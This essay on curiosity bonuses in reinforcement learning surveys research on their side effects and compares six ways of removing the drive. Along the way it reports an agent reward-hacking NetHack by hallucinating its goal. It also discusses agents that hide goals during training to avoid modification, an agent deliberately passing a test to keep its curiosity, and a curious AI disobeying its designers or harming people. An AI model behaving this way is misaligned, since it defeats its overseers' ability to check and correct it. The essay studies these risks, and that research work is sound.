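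In other environments, the bonus improved the final behaviour. In the world with red and blue doors, agents with the curiosity module learned the task in all ten runs and took a more direct path between the doors than agents without a bonus. In a larger room with a locked door, only agents with a count bonus learned the task. They did so in four of ten runs, or six when the researchers added generalized reward matching, a correction meant to leave the best policy unchanged. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues conclude that the side effects of such bonuses may be less undesirable than earlier work suggests.

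These agents received the bonus until the end of training, so the study doesn't show how quickly their habits would have faded without it. But the researchers tested the finished networks, so the extra wandering came from what the agents had already learned.

The agents that played near skulls in *Montezuma's Revenge* are a more worrying example. Burda and colleagues also saw them getting on and off disappearing bridges and noticed similar behaviour in *Pitfall*.

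In one game that the researchers recorded, the curiosity bonus jumped at four moments when the agent lost a life and at eight when it narrowly escaped an enemy. Because the agent's estimate of future curiosity reward continued past "game over", dying had little downside beyond having to replay familiar rooms. That is reasonable in a game that restarts, but a machine in a chemical plant with the same bonus would have learned to treat an accident as an interesting event followed by a short delay.

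Burda and colleagues don't report how often this happened. The agents were still receiving the bonus, which favoured what they did, so their behaviour around the skulls shows that a bonus can attract an agent to danger, but it isn't evidence that the attraction would last after the bonus is removed.

An added reward can also do harm by making an agent better at finding loopholes. In *Motif* (2023), researchers trained agents to play the dungeon game *NetHack* with an intrinsic reward derived from an AI model's judgements. Agents that received only this reward survived longer and behaved more like human players. The researchers then combined it with a reward for reaching the Oracle, a character deep in the dungeon. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that the agent succeeded in 40 percent of attempts, which surprised the researchers until they watched it play. It had learned to make its character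 hallucinate, so that something else on the screen looked like the Oracle. This counted as success because the reward code checked only whether the Oracle's symbol was next to the player.

*Motif* calls this "misalignment by composition", because the behaviour stopped matching human intuition when the researchers combined the two rewards. The intrinsic reward was not a bonus for novelty, so the case is only indirect evidence about curiosity. The researchers speculate that the reward let the agent explore more deeply and so reach rarer parts of the game. If they are right, a curiosity bonus could have the same effect. Setting the bonus's weight to zero afterwards would not close a loophole the agent had already found, because exploiting it would still earn task reward.

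### How a preference could become a goal

A robot that drifts toward flickering screens has a preference, but it may not have a plan. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) say in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that an agent plans toward an internally represented goal if it consistently chooses actions by predicting whether they will lead to certain outcomes it favours.

PlaNet, an agent from 2018, learns one model that predicts what its actions will lead to and another that predicts the reward. It tries out many sequences of actions in the first model, scores them with the second, and keeps improving the best ones. If engineers trained such an agent with a curiosity bonus, the reward model would learn to predict the bonus too, and the agent would plan to get it. It would keep doing so after they set the bonus's weight, λ, to zero, until the reward model stopped predicting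 the bonus. Ngo and colleagues point out that if the learned reward is wrong, a better model of the world can make the agent more dangerous, because it plans more competently toward the wrong goal.

"The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective" uses the rule that, other things being equal, an advanced agent is more likely to learn goals that are more consistently correlated with reward. For example, acquiring resources helps with so many tasks that training could reinforce it as a goal in itself. The same reasoning applies to curiosity, perhaps more strongly. Suppose an agent trains on 100 different tasks with the same curiosity bonus in each. Finding keys earns reward in one task and stacking boxes in another, while seeing something new earns reward in all 100.

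An agent could acquire terminal curiosity, a desire to explore for its own sake, without ever receiving a curiosity bonus. Ngo and colleagues describe an experiment in which agents earned a reward for opening boxes and needed one key for each box. During training there were always more boxes than keys, so picking up every key was a good strategy. When the researchers provided more keys than boxes, the agents still collected large numbers of keys, most of which they could not use. Collecting keys had been a means to the reward, but it had come to work like an end. Exploring is a means to reward in many tasks, so it could become an end in the same way. Removing the bonus, or never adding one, would not rule that out.

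Such a goal may also have no natural limit. An earlier online draft of *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* lists "having more novel experiences" and "understand the world" among the goals an agent could extend almost indefinitely. An agent might instead learn to want only a moderate number of new experiences, but the draft argues that there is little reason to expect this, especially because many developers try to build systems that generalise as far as possible.

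Even a weak taste for novelty could be dangerous because there is no limit on how much total value an agent can get from it. An agent might assign a value of 100 to leaving a forest standing and 0.001 to each new fact it learns. In the laboratory, where it can learn only a few hundred facts, it will always protect the forest. If it later becomes able to learn a million facts by taking the forest apart, those facts would be worth 1,000 to it, so it would destroy the forest even though its values had not changed.

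Further training might not correct such an agent. Ngo and colleagues contrast two agents that have the same unwanted goal. One thinks only about the present, so it pursues the goal during training, loses reward and changes. The other plans over a long period and knows it is in training. It does the task well and waits, because it can see that a high score will make its developers less likely to alter it and more likely to use it. The training then reinforces the goal that led it to behave well. A curious agent like this would score highly with its curiosity bonus set to zero, and would start exploring when it judged that nobody could stop it.

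The argument is mainly about systems that plan over long periods. According to the earlier draft, most agents of its time probably followed learned rules of thumb without representing outcomes, and no game-playing agent trained with a curiosity bonus is known to have hidden a goal.

The best example of curiosity as a goal comes from animals, including humans. In 1948, the psychologist Edward Tolman described experiments in which rats learned their way around a maze with no food in it. Once food appeared, they did better than rats that had received food from the start. *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* (2026), a review, says the curiosity of children and animals is hard to explain as the pursuit of external rewards. People give up money, sleep and sometimes safety to find things out, so a built-in drive can plausibly produce terminal curiosity in a capable mind.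 We can infer little from this about what would remain without the drive, because no one has been able to turn it off in a person who grew up with it.

### A test for terminal curiosity

An agent that seeks information as a means behaves much like one that seeks it as an end, as long as information is useful and easy to get. Making information harder to get could show which kind of agent it is. In *Doing the right thing for the right reason*, Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023) developed a test of this kind to find out why artificial agents help each other, and the method could also apply to curiosity.

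In one type of animal experiment, a rat has to press a lever 2 times for its first piece of food, 4 times for the next, then 8, 16 and 32. The point at which it gives up measures how much it wants the food. Other experiments make the reward worthless and test whether the animal carries on. If it does, the action is a habit rather than a purposeful one.

Mao and colleagues built a simulated world with a tall agent and a short one. The short agent can eat only yellow fruit and can't reach the fruit that grows on trees. The tall agent can reach and eat everything, but it can't see which fruit is yellow. The tall agent can help by picking a yellow fruit that the short agent has tried and failed to reach, then dropping it. To make helping a greater sacrifice, the researchers separated the yellow fruit from the red fruit with a desert up to 20 squares wide, where the tall agent finds nothing to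 eat. They stopped training the agents' networks before the test and included desert widths that were not used in training, so the agents had to adapt using only their memory of recent events.

Agents whose reward function gave weight to the other agent's reward kept helping at greater sacrifice to themselves than more self-interested agents did. The researchers already knew which agents had this built-in motive, so the result is some evidence that the test can detect such a motive.

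The test also needs a control. Someone who keeps volunteering at a charity after the date they wanted to impress has left seems to care about the charity, but they might just never react to costs. Mao and colleagues therefore require an agent to keep up the behaviour of interest as its cost rises, and also to cut back on neutral behaviour when the cost of that rises. Their agents differed only in how they responded to the cost of helping, so the control has not yet distinguished one agent from another.

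For the key robot, a tester could reveal which room holds the key and then leave another door ajar along the way. Looking inside can't help with the search. If every step of delay costs the robot 0.01, its response might follow one of three patterns:

- A robot that wants only the key walks past, even if looking would take a single step.
- A robot with terminal curiosity worth 0.05 looks in when the detour takes fewer than five steps and walks past when it takes more.
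- A robot with a fixed habit looks in whether the detour takes five steps or fifty. It would probably also keep up other pointless habits, such as touching a wall panel, when those become expensive.

The test measures whether the motive exists and how strong it is. A designer could run it before and after setting λ to zero to see whether the amount the robot will give up to look inside a room falls from 0.05 toward zero.

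The test can still go wrong. A robot that expects more searches tomorrow has a good reason to look into rooms today, so the tester has to make clear to it that the information will never be useful. A test that starts with a large penalty for looking will miss a weak taste for novelty, which could be enough to cause the trouble with the forest. The test also assumes that the agent isn't trying to pass, but an agent that recognises the experiment and wants to keep its curiosity could deliberately walk past every door.

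### Would a maximally curious AI protect people?

Byrnes regards a curiosity drive as dangerous because it competes with what people want from an AI. Elon Musk took almost the opposite view in 2023, while launching xAI. He said the safest approach he could think of was to make an AI maximally curious and truth-seeking. He expected such an AI to try to understand the universe and to favour humanity, because a world with people is more interesting than one without, as Earth is more interesting than Mars. He preferred this to programming morality into an AI, since someone would have to decide whose morality to use. He also worried that an AI given an explicit idea of good behaviour could easily switch to doing the opposite.

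The blogger Scott Alexander replied to Musk in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). He shares Musk's affection for curiosity and his unease about giving an AI one culture's values. He would welcome an AI that had understanding the universe as one of its goals, but he doubts that being interesting protects anyone. Many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and their experiments usually harm the flies. Alexander argues that a curious AI might find human suffering as informative as human happiness, and might keep half of humanity miserable as a control group.

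Curiosity about something also fades as it becomes familiar. Alexander writes that scientists have sometimes built colonies of happy, well-adjusted rats to see what would happen, then moved on to other experiments. Similarly, the agents that Burda and colleagues trained on the RND bonus alone picked up keys and other objects in *Montezuma's Revenge* while this was new to them, which raised their scores. Once it became repetitive, they had no reason to continue, so their scores did not stay high. A bonus that fades makes an agent less likely to get stuck in front of a screen, but the agent could also lose interest in people, which is a drawback for Musk's purposes.

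An AI that remained interested in people might not need to keep them alive. Alexander suggests it could scan them and run simplified simulations, which would take fewer resources than studying a planet full of human beings.

Alexander's other objection is that nobody knows how to give an AI the intended kind of curiosity. Suppose developers reward an AI whenever it does something that looks curious, and it goes on to discover lost cities in Guatemala and send probes to the moons of Neptune. Many different goals could produce this behavior. The AI might want to know the position of every atom in the solar system, which would be easiest if the solar system were empty. Or its curiosity might be based on a mathematical measure of complexity that ranks random noise above people, and it might eventually replace people with noise. He calls the last scenario exaggerated, but agents with prediction-error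 bonuses do prefer static to a maze they could explore, which their designers did not intend.

Musk could answer that an advanced AI would have a richer sense of what is interesting. That may be true, but his argument works only if that sense is the same as ours or close to it. Soares's distinction between curious behaviour and valuing curiosity raises another problem. An AI could investigate humanity thoroughly because doing so helped with some other goal, and its developers could mistake this for the fascination Musk is counting on. Once it had learned what it needed, it would have no further reason to care whether people were interesting.

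Exploring without limit raises a different concern. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020), Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Marcus Hutter studied agents that are guaranteed to approach the best possible performance in any computable environment. Such an agent has to keep testing whether something it has avoided might be better. They proved that, under an assumption about how dangerous the real environment is, the agent will eventually be destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1. If an agent has a 0.1 percent chance each day of trying something it can't undo, the chance that it has done so is 63 percent after 1,000 days and more than 99 percent after 5,000.

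The theorem applies to any agent with the guarantee, even one that has no curiosity bonus and explores only for the sake of its task. An agent that stops exploring when more information isn't worth the risk gives up the guarantee but may survive. Cohen and colleagues proposed an agent that explores by handing control to a human mentor, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. It aims only to do about as well as the mentor, and it never has to try something just because nobody has tried it.

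Alexander's last argument is that designers need to be able to correct an AI if they turn out to be wrong. If Musk builds an AI that follows orders, he can order it to be as curious as possible and tell it to stop if it starts dissecting people. An AI whose deepest goal is curiosity would have no particular reason to obey him. Designers who plan to remove a curiosity bonus after early training run the same risk if the agent has by then come to value discovery for its own sake.

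## By what methods can the drive be taken out?

Designers can switch off a curiosity bonus at once, but the agent still has what it learned from the bonus. The six methods compared here differ mainly in how they deal with that learning.

### Setting the bonus weight to zero

The most direct method is to set λ to zero and keep training the agent on its task. The agent is then rewarded only for the task, so the policy that earns the most reward is also the best one for the task. But the agent may fail to learn this policy, or may lose skills during training.

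Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, tried this in *Montezuma's Revenge* with a random network distillation (RND) bonus. They adapted an earlier method, Policy-Invariant Explicit Shaping, which lowers the bonus's weight to zero in equal steps. The weight reached zero halfway through training, leaving the second half for the agents to improve their play on game reward alone. Over 20 runs, the agents did well at first, but their scores dropped quickly as the weight neared zero and never recovered. They finished below agents that kept the full bonus, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059).

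This is discouraging for Byrnes's suggestion, because these agents had already learned to score when they lost the bonus. The experiment doesn't establish why they got worse. Points in this game may come too rarely to sustain the long sequences of moves between them. If so, the policy decayed much as the curiosity-trained *Super Mario Bros.* agent's did, and losing the bonus would do less harm to an agent that gets task rewards more often or plans ahead.

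After designers set λ to zero, the learned preference fades gradually, and only where the agent keeps learning. If the agent has separate value functions for task and curiosity, designers can speed this up by deleting the curiosity estimate. For the key robot, this would remove the value of 10 it gives the flickering screen. But the robot learned its task estimate while it was behaving curiously. If it is two steps from the key and habitually watches the screen for ten steps first, its task estimate is 0.9¹², or 0.28, when it should be 0.9², or 0.81. Only further training corrects this error. If the robot also has a separate policy network, deleting a value function does not change its habits.

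### Training a separate task policy

Instead of weaning a curious policy off its bonus, designers can train two policies and deploy the one that never had a bonus. Whitney, Bloesch and colleagues (2021), in *Decoupled Exploration and Exploitation Policies for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, call their version DEEP. It works as follows:

1. The agent acts, and stores what it saw, what it did and how much task reward it received.
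2. An exploration policy learns from this record using only a count-based bonus.
3. A task policy learns from the same record using only the task reward.
4. To choose an action during training, the agent multiplies the two policies' probabilities for each action and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the task policy gives three doors probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent, and the exploration policy gives them 10, 30 and 60 percent. Multiplying the two gives 0.06, 0.09 and 0.06. Rescaled to sum to 1, these products mean the agent picks the middle door 43 percent of the time and each of the others 29 percent. It mostly explores options to which the task policy gives some weight. After training, the agent uses only the task policy.

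DEEP also recalculates each bonus from the latest counts whenever the exploration policy learns from it. Many agents store the bonus with the experience, so they keep learning from rewards for places that are no longer new.

Whitney and colleagues compared agents on a 40-by-40 grid with one goal, giving each agent records of 20 attempts by a skilled policy at the start. An agent without a bonus quickly learned the best route, while one with an ordinary bonus kept wandering. DEEP's task policy learned as fast as the agent without a bonus, even though DEEP explored far more of the grid than either. Few experiments give agents a skilled player's experience at the start, and in this one the ordinary bonus only hindered learning. But the grid is tiny, and the records already showed where the goal was.

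In simulated robot-control tasks with frequent rewards, an ordinary bonus often made agents learn worse, but DEEP did not. When rewards were sparse, agents using DEEP needed several times less experience than agents that explored by varying their actions at random.

*Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration* (Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues, 2022) divides the work slightly differently. An exploring policy learns from the task reward plus the bonus and collects all the data. A second policy learns from that data using only the task reward. One test is DeepSea, a grid in which the agent drops one row per step and must move right every time to reach a reward of 1, though each move right carries a small penalty. An agent moving at random almost never succeeds on a large grid. In the other test, Hallway, exploring conflicts with earning reward.

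Agents trained with several versions of the method learned in up to 40 percent fewer steps than agents with an ordinary bonus, and in some tasks they reached higher scores. They were also less sensitive to the weight of the bonus and how quickly it faded, which are both hard to set well in advance.

The main difficulty is that the task policy has to learn from the exploring policy's actions. If the task policy would take the lift 90 percent of the time, for example, and the exploring policy takes it 1 percent of the time, a standard correction counts every recorded lift ride 0.9/0.01 = 90 times, so a single unlucky ride can swing the whole estimate. Schäfer and colleagues saw learning become unstable in several tasks, and found that penalising divergence between the two policies helped.

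Chen and colleagues adapted this approach in their Atari comparison by pulling the curious policy toward the task policy. In the games where an RND bonus beats no bonus, the adapted method averaged 1.54 and ordinary RND averaged 384.57, with scores measured relative to an agent trained on task reward alone.

The size of the gap is uncertain, because the 95 percent confidence interval for ordinary RND runs from 86 to 757, and a few games in which an agent without a bonus scores almost nothing may account for much of the gap. But the adapted method's interval, 1.1 to 2.1, is far below that range. The adapted method probably fails because a task policy that has never received a reward has learned nothing useful, and tying the curious policy too tightly to it stops the curious policy from exploring, so neither finds the reward. If the tie is too loose, the task policy has to learn from actions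 it would never take.

Where the method works, it deals with the preference better than setting λ to zero, because the deployed policy never receives reward for novelty. That policy could still develop a preference for exploring because exploring leads to task reward, as the agents that hoarded useless keys did for keys.

### Agent57 and its 32 degrees of curiosity

Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, had already trained 32 policies side by side, building on an earlier agent called Never Give Up. Their agent was the first to beat the standard human benchmark in all 57 games of a widely used Atari set. Policy number j learns from

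total rewardⱼ = extrinsic reward + λⱼ × curiosity bonus

with a different weight for each policy, starting from zero. The least curious policies also look furthest ahead. Before each game, a controller chooses which policy will play. Half the time it picks at random, and otherwise it favours policies that have scored well in the last 160 games or that it has seldom tried. Only the game's own score counts in this choice.

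One of the 32 policies has a weight of zero on the curiosity bonus, so designers could use it as an incurious agent, but sharing a network with curious policies can make it worse at its task. In a small experiment, the researchers put an agent in an empty 15-by-15 room with a coin that was worth 1 point and ended the attempt. The best policy for the task is to walk straight to the coin, whereas the best policy for a curious agent is to avoid the coin and visit every other square. When all the policies shared one network, the zero-weight policy became worse at fetching the coin as the researchers raised the weights of the others. The zero-weight policy received no bonus, but the network also had to represent the much larger values of the curious policies.

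The remedy was to estimate task reward and curiosity reward in separate networks and add the estimates. This made the zero-weight policy far more robust. In *Surround*, winning a round resets the board and ends the supply of new positions. An earlier version of the agent with a shared network played this game no better than chance, and separating the networks brought it close to a perfect score. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), which builds on Agent57, also recommends the separation for cases where the curiosity reward and the task reward favor different behavior.

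Agent57 also shows that choosing the best-scoring policy does not always remove curiosity. In *Gravitar* and *James Bond*, the best-scoring policies were curious early in training and less so later, as Byrnes would expect. In *Hero*, a strongly curious policy usually scored best throughout training. A developer who deployed the top scorer in that game would have deployed a curious agent, and insisting on zero weight for curiosity would probably have lowered the score.

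### Limiting what curiosity may cost

A different approach keeps the bonus but forbids the agent to sacrifice task reward for it. Chen and colleagues call their version Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization, or EIPO. If J_E(π) is the task reward that policy π can expect and J_E+I(π) is its expected total with the bonus, the aim is to

maximise J_E+I(π), subject to J_E(π) = the highest J_E that any policy achieves

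An agent that met this condition exactly would use curiosity only to choose between policies that are equally good for the task.

Nobody knows the highest achievable task reward in advance, so EIPO trains a second policy on task reward alone and uses it as the benchmark. The curious policy then learns from

(1 + α) × extrinsic reward + curiosity bonus

where α is a multiplier that the program adjusts during training:

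α ← α − step size × (curious policy's task reward − benchmark policy's task reward)

If α is 1, the step size is 0.1, and the curious policy earns 8 while the benchmark earns 10, α rises to 1.2. The weight of the bonus relative to the task, 1/(1 + α), then falls from 0.50 to 0.45. If the curious policy earns more than the benchmark, α falls and the bonus gets more weight. The two policies take turns collecting data, and each learns from the other's experience. They switch when the current stage stops producing improvement.

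In the small world with the distracting corridor, α fell during the first half-million steps, while the agent was searching, and rose after it had found the goal. Across the 61 Atari games, a random EIPO run had a 65 percent chance of beating a random run without a bonus, compared with 49 percent for ordinary RND. In the games where RND helps, EIPO averaged 436 and RND 385, but the uncertainty is wide enough that the difference could be chance. The gains were less consistent with the intrinsic curiosity module in place of RND. In most games α rose during training, but in *Carnival* it fell near the end and the score jumped at the same time, so more curiosity late in training seems to have helped that agent.

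EIPO does not prove that the finished policy is the best one for the task, because the benchmark is itself a learned policy. It also does little to remove a preference for novelty, because the bonus's weight never reaches zero and the constraint limits curiosity only where it reduces task reward. Once the key robot has no keys left to fetch, it loses no task reward by going to watch the screen, so EIPO would allow it. Designers could deploy the benchmark policy instead, but it shares its image-processing layers with the curious policy, and the method works only if the two behave alike.

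### Rewards that cancel out

Extra rewards can go wrong even when they have nothing to do with curiosity. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) describes a bicycle-riding robot that was rewarded for moving toward a goal. It rode in small circles, collecting the reward repeatedly without ever reaching the goal.

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a kind of extra reward that cannot cause this. The designer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and the extra reward for moving from s to s′ is

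F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discounted extra reward from three steps is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)]

The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), which cancel. The Φ(s₂) terms cancel in the same way, leaving γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). After T steps the sum is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). Since γ is below 1, the first term shrinks toward zero as T grows, as long as the potentials are bounded, and the sum approaches −Φ(s₀). This depends only on the starting state, so every policy's return changes by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same.

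Suppose the corridor has a potential of 2, the lost-property office has a potential of 5, and γ is 0.9. The key robot gets 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5 for entering the office and 0.9 × 2 − 5 = −3.2 for leaving it. Walking back and forth between them gains the robot nothing in the long run, because the discounted total of these rewards approaches −2, the same as it would get by going straight to the key and carrying on from there.

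*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) states the theorem's converse, with its conditions. If designers know nothing about how the environment works, no other kind of extra reward for moving between situations is guaranteed to be safe. In tasks that end, the leftover γᵀΦ(s_T) depends on where the agent finishes, so designers usually set the potential of every final situation to zero.

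Eric Wiewiora showed in 2003 that a simple agent that keeps its estimates in a table and receives such a reward behaves exactly like one that gets no extra reward but starts with Φ(s) as its estimate for each situation. The reward acts as a hint that the agent checks against experience, which is close to what Byrnes wants from curiosity early in training.

### Making a curiosity bonus cancel out

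Curiosity bonuses don't have this form. They depend on everything the agent has seen, and often on a network that is still learning. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, found a simple way to convert them. The agent receives its bonuses as usual until the last step of the attempt, when the program takes them all back:

final adjustment = −(F₀/γᴺ⁻¹ + F₁/γᴺ⁻² + … + F_N−2/γ)

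where Fₙ is the bonus at step n and N is the number of steps. The divisions work like interest. A penalty counts for less if it comes later, so it has to be larger to cancel an earlier reward. With γ at 0.9, bonuses of 1 on the first two steps of a three-step attempt add up to 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 from the starting point. The final penalty is 1/0.81 + 1/0.9 = 2.35, which from the starting point is worth 0.81 × 2.35 = 1.9.

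The proof starts with an agent partway through an attempt. Any bonus it collects from then on will cancel out by the end. The agent must still repay the bonuses it has already received, but nothing it does next can change that amount, so curiosity can't affect which action is best. The proof requires that attempts end and that a bonus not depend on what the agent does later. RND and the intrinsic curiosity module meet the second condition. Most empowerment rewards don't, because they depend partly on future actions.

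Generalized reward matching, which Forbes and colleagues introduced in the longer 2024 paper, allows repayment at other times. A matching function m(t, i) sets what share of the bonus from step i the agent repays at step t:

adjusted bonus at t = Fₜ − Σ γⁱ⁻ᵗ Fᵢ m(t, i), summed over all steps i up to t

The shares repaid for each bonus must add up to 1 by the end, and no repayment may come before the bonus. Repaying a bonus in full immediately cancels it, while repaying it all on the last step gives the earlier method. The formula provably covers every potential-based reward that leaves the best policies unchanged.

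They tested it in a grid world where the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal worth 1 point. In one setting, the discount factor γ was 0.995, and the agent received a bonus of 0.025 on its first visit to a square in each attempt, half of that on the second visit, a third on the third, and so on. When the agent is next to the goal, waiting one step reduces the goal's discounted value by about 0.005. A fourth visit to the same square earns 0.00625, so an agent with the ordinary bonus gains by delaying.

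| Reward | Training steps needed | Steps per attempt afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | Never learned | 635 |
| Ordinary bonus | 6.1 million | 62 |
| Bonus repaid at the end | 1.3 million | 51 |
| Bonus repaid after 10 steps | 1.2 million | 38 |
| Bonus repaid after 1 step | 1.7 million | 38 |

The versions in this table that take back the bonuses also subtract the average bonus from each one. Without that correction, taking the bonuses back at the end failed completely. The agent got small rewards throughout and a huge penalty at the finish, so it could learn that finishing is bad. In a separate test on a path along a cliff edge, a simple agent with an RND bonus never reached its goal. An agent that took back the bonus at the end, with the same correction, scored as well as one with no bonus.

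These successes did not carry over to *Montezuma's Revenge*. In the 2025 experiments, agents that received the offsetting penalty at the end of an attempt never scored a point. With γ at 0.99, offsetting a bonus of 1 from the start of a 1,000-step attempt requires a penalty of about 23,000 at the end, and such penalties ruined learning. Shorter delays worked better, but even with the best delay, a single step, agents scored significantly below plain RND.

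Forbes and colleagues responded with a method called ADOPS, which intervenes only when curiosity would change which action the agent prefers. The agent keeps separate estimates of task reward and curiosity reward. If one corridor is worth 5 for the task with no curiosity value and another is worth 4 with a curiosity value of 3, the totals are 5 and 7, and the agent would take the corridor that is worse for the task. ADOPS cuts the second corridor's bonus by just over 2, which brings its total below 5. If the curiosity value had been 0.5, the total would already have been below 5, and ADOPS would have left the bonus alone. This example simplifies the actual rule, which compares each action with the average under the agent's current policy. The method doesn't need attempts to end. Its proof assumes accurate value estimates and a learning algorithm that never settles on a policy when changing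 one action would clearly be better.

All the versions of ADOPS had higher average scores than plain RND in *Montezuma's Revenge*, and the difference was significant for one that introduced the correction gradually. The ADOPS agents kept their scores in the second half of training, unlike the agents whose bonus weight went to zero. They also kept a bonus, so the experiment is better evidence for making curiosity harmless than for removing it.

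Bahrpeyma warns that theorems of this kind describe the best policy, not what a neural network will learn during training. In theory, adding the same constant to every potential does not affect an agent's choices, but Müller and Kudenko found in 2025 that it measurably changed how well deep networks learned.

The guarantee therefore provides little information about a preference the agent picks up before it reaches the best policy. Taking the bonuses back at the end relies on such a preference. Forbes and colleagues explain that the long delay makes it hard for the agent to discover that its bonuses are worthless, so it keeps exploring. If training stops too soon, the agent still wrongly believes that novelty increases its total reward. A far-sighted agent might recognize immediately that the bonuses are worthless and gain nothing from them. In the grid world's easiest setting, this method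 slowed learning compared with the ordinary bonus, and the researchers suspect that the agents had learned too early to ignore the bonuses.

### Training a new agent on a curious agent's data

Designers can also throw the curious agent away and keep only its records:

1. A curious agent explores, and the program stores each situation, action and result.
2. The designers go through the records and work out how much task reward each step would have earned.
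3. A new network with random weights learns from the relabelled records, without acting in the world itself.

In *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data* (2022), Denis Yarats, David Brandfonbrener and colleagues gathered data with exploring agents that received no task reward, then trained other agents on it, a method they called ExORL. On this data, ordinary learning algorithms matched or beat algorithms designed for learning from fixed records, so the variety of the data mattered more than the sophistication of the algorithm.

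The new agent inherits no weights, value estimates or habits, and never receives a curiosity bonus. It also has no reason to imitate the behavior in the records, because it compares outcomes. If some records show the curious robot looking in at a door on its way to the key and others show it walking past, the new agent can work out that the two-step detour multiplies the value of the key by 0.9², or 0.81, and skip it. But if the curious robot never walked past a door, the records don't show what happens when a robot does, and the new agent has to guess. It can't test its guesses either, whereas a task policy that trains alongside an explorer can, once the explorer starts to follow its suggestions.

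Relabelling works only if designers can recognise success in a record, which is easy for a gripper closing on a key but much harder for a promising step toward a new solar cell. The new agent also has to learn everything from scratch, which may be practical for a robot-control policy but very expensive for a large model. It could still acquire terminal curiosity of its own if the task rewards exploring often enough.

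### Copying the behaviour into a new network

Distillation needs less experience, because the new network learns from the old agent's decisions instead of learning everything from rewards. For each situation, the old agent (the teacher) provides a probability for every action, and the new network (the student) adjusts its weights until its own probabilities match. RND uses the same procedure, with a random network as the teacher.

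In distillation, a student model copies the teacher's behaviour, including its faults. If the teacher detours to one door in five, a student that copies it perfectly will too. Distillation therefore makes sense only after another method has suppressed the curious behaviour. It might then also remove preferences that the teacher still has but no longer acts on.

The key robot from the earlier example values the screen at 10 but always has a key worth 12 to fetch. A student that learns from the robot's choices during those searches gets no examples of trips to the screen. It has no obvious way to learn that the screen is worth 10, and when the keys run out it may do something other than go to the screen. If it also learns from the robot's value estimates, it copies the 10 too. Designers who want to leave the preference behind should therefore have the student copy the teacher's actions but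 not its value estimates, and choose situations in which the teacher behaves as they wish.

The closest evidence comes from language models. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Bruce Lee, Addie Foote and colleagues studied models trained to suppress unwanted knowledge or skills. A little further training usually brings the suppressed skill back, which means it was still in the network. When they trained a randomly initialised student model on the suppressed model's outputs (distillation), the student learned the good behaviour and was much harder to retrain in the unwanted skill. If the curiosity drive works like a skill in this respect, suppressing it and then distilling would remove more of it than suppression alone.

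But a preference can also pass from one model to another through data that seem unrelated to it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues gave a teacher model a fondness for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A student model trained on the lists became fonder of owls, although the lists never mentioned them. This happened when teacher and student started from the same underlying model, and generally not when they started from different ones. A student with fresh random weights should therefore be safer than a copy of the teacher, although it takes longer to train.

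Neither study involved a curiosity drive or an agent that explores. They also leave open what a student would learn from a teacher that is hiding a goal. It might copy only the good behaviour, or it might learn the underlying rule of behaving well only when watched.

### The six methods compared

| Method | What it guarantees | Main cost | What happens to a learned preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set λ to zero and keep training | Training aims only at the task | Scores may fall and stay down | It fades where the agent keeps learning |
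| Deploy a separate task policy | The deployed policy never earns a bonus | The policy must learn from another's actions | The bonus doesn't teach it one, but shared layers can interfere |
| Limit the cost of curiosity (EIPO) | Nothing firm, since the benchmark is a learner | Two policies and a multiplier to train | It can survive wherever it costs no task reward |
| Make the bonus cancel out or correct it (ADOPS) | The best policies stay the same, under the proofs' conditions | Repayment fails in long games, and ADOPS needs good value estimates | It should fade by the time the agent reaches the best policy |
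| Train a new agent on relabelled data | The new agent never earns a bonus | Learning starts again and depends on broad records | The new agent doesn't inherit it |
| Distil the behaviour into a new network | Nothing | The student copies the teacher's faults | The student copies it if it shows in the teacher's outputs |

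## Does it matter when the drive is removed?

If designers remove the curiosity drive too early, the agent has not yet learned what it needs, including the habit of seeking information for a purpose. If they remove it too late, the agent's taste for novelty may have become fixed, and a capable agent may have its own reasons to keep it.

Yudkowsky and Soares's example of the odd patches of dirt shows the danger of removing the drive early. Suppose again that one patch in 200 hides treasure. An agent that digs out of curiosity will eventually learn that digging is worthwhile. But if its designers end the curiosity bonus after 100 digs, there is a 61 percent chance that the agent has found nothing, and it may conclude that digging is a waste of effort and never dig again. If they wait until 1,000 digs, the chance that it has found nothing is below 1 percent.

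Early removal may do the most harm on complex tasks. Robots at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST) learned to follow instructions such as "push left magenta dumbbell", some with a reward for curiosity and some without. According to OIST's *Success rate of robots with and without curiosity* (2026), the curious robots learned significantly faster, especially on pushing tasks, which require a robot to identify the right shape and colour, go to the object, and push it in the right direction. But none of these robots lost the reward partway through training.

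Waiting also lengthens the time an agent needs to unlearn what the bonus taught it, though perhaps by less than one might expect. The key robot's estimate for the flickering screen climbed toward 10 and then took about 460 unrewarded visits to fall below 0.1. If the designers had cut the bonus after ten steps of watching, the estimate would have reached only about 1, a tenth as high, but would still have taken about 225 visits, or roughly half as long, to fall below 0.1.

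### Reducing the bonus on a schedule

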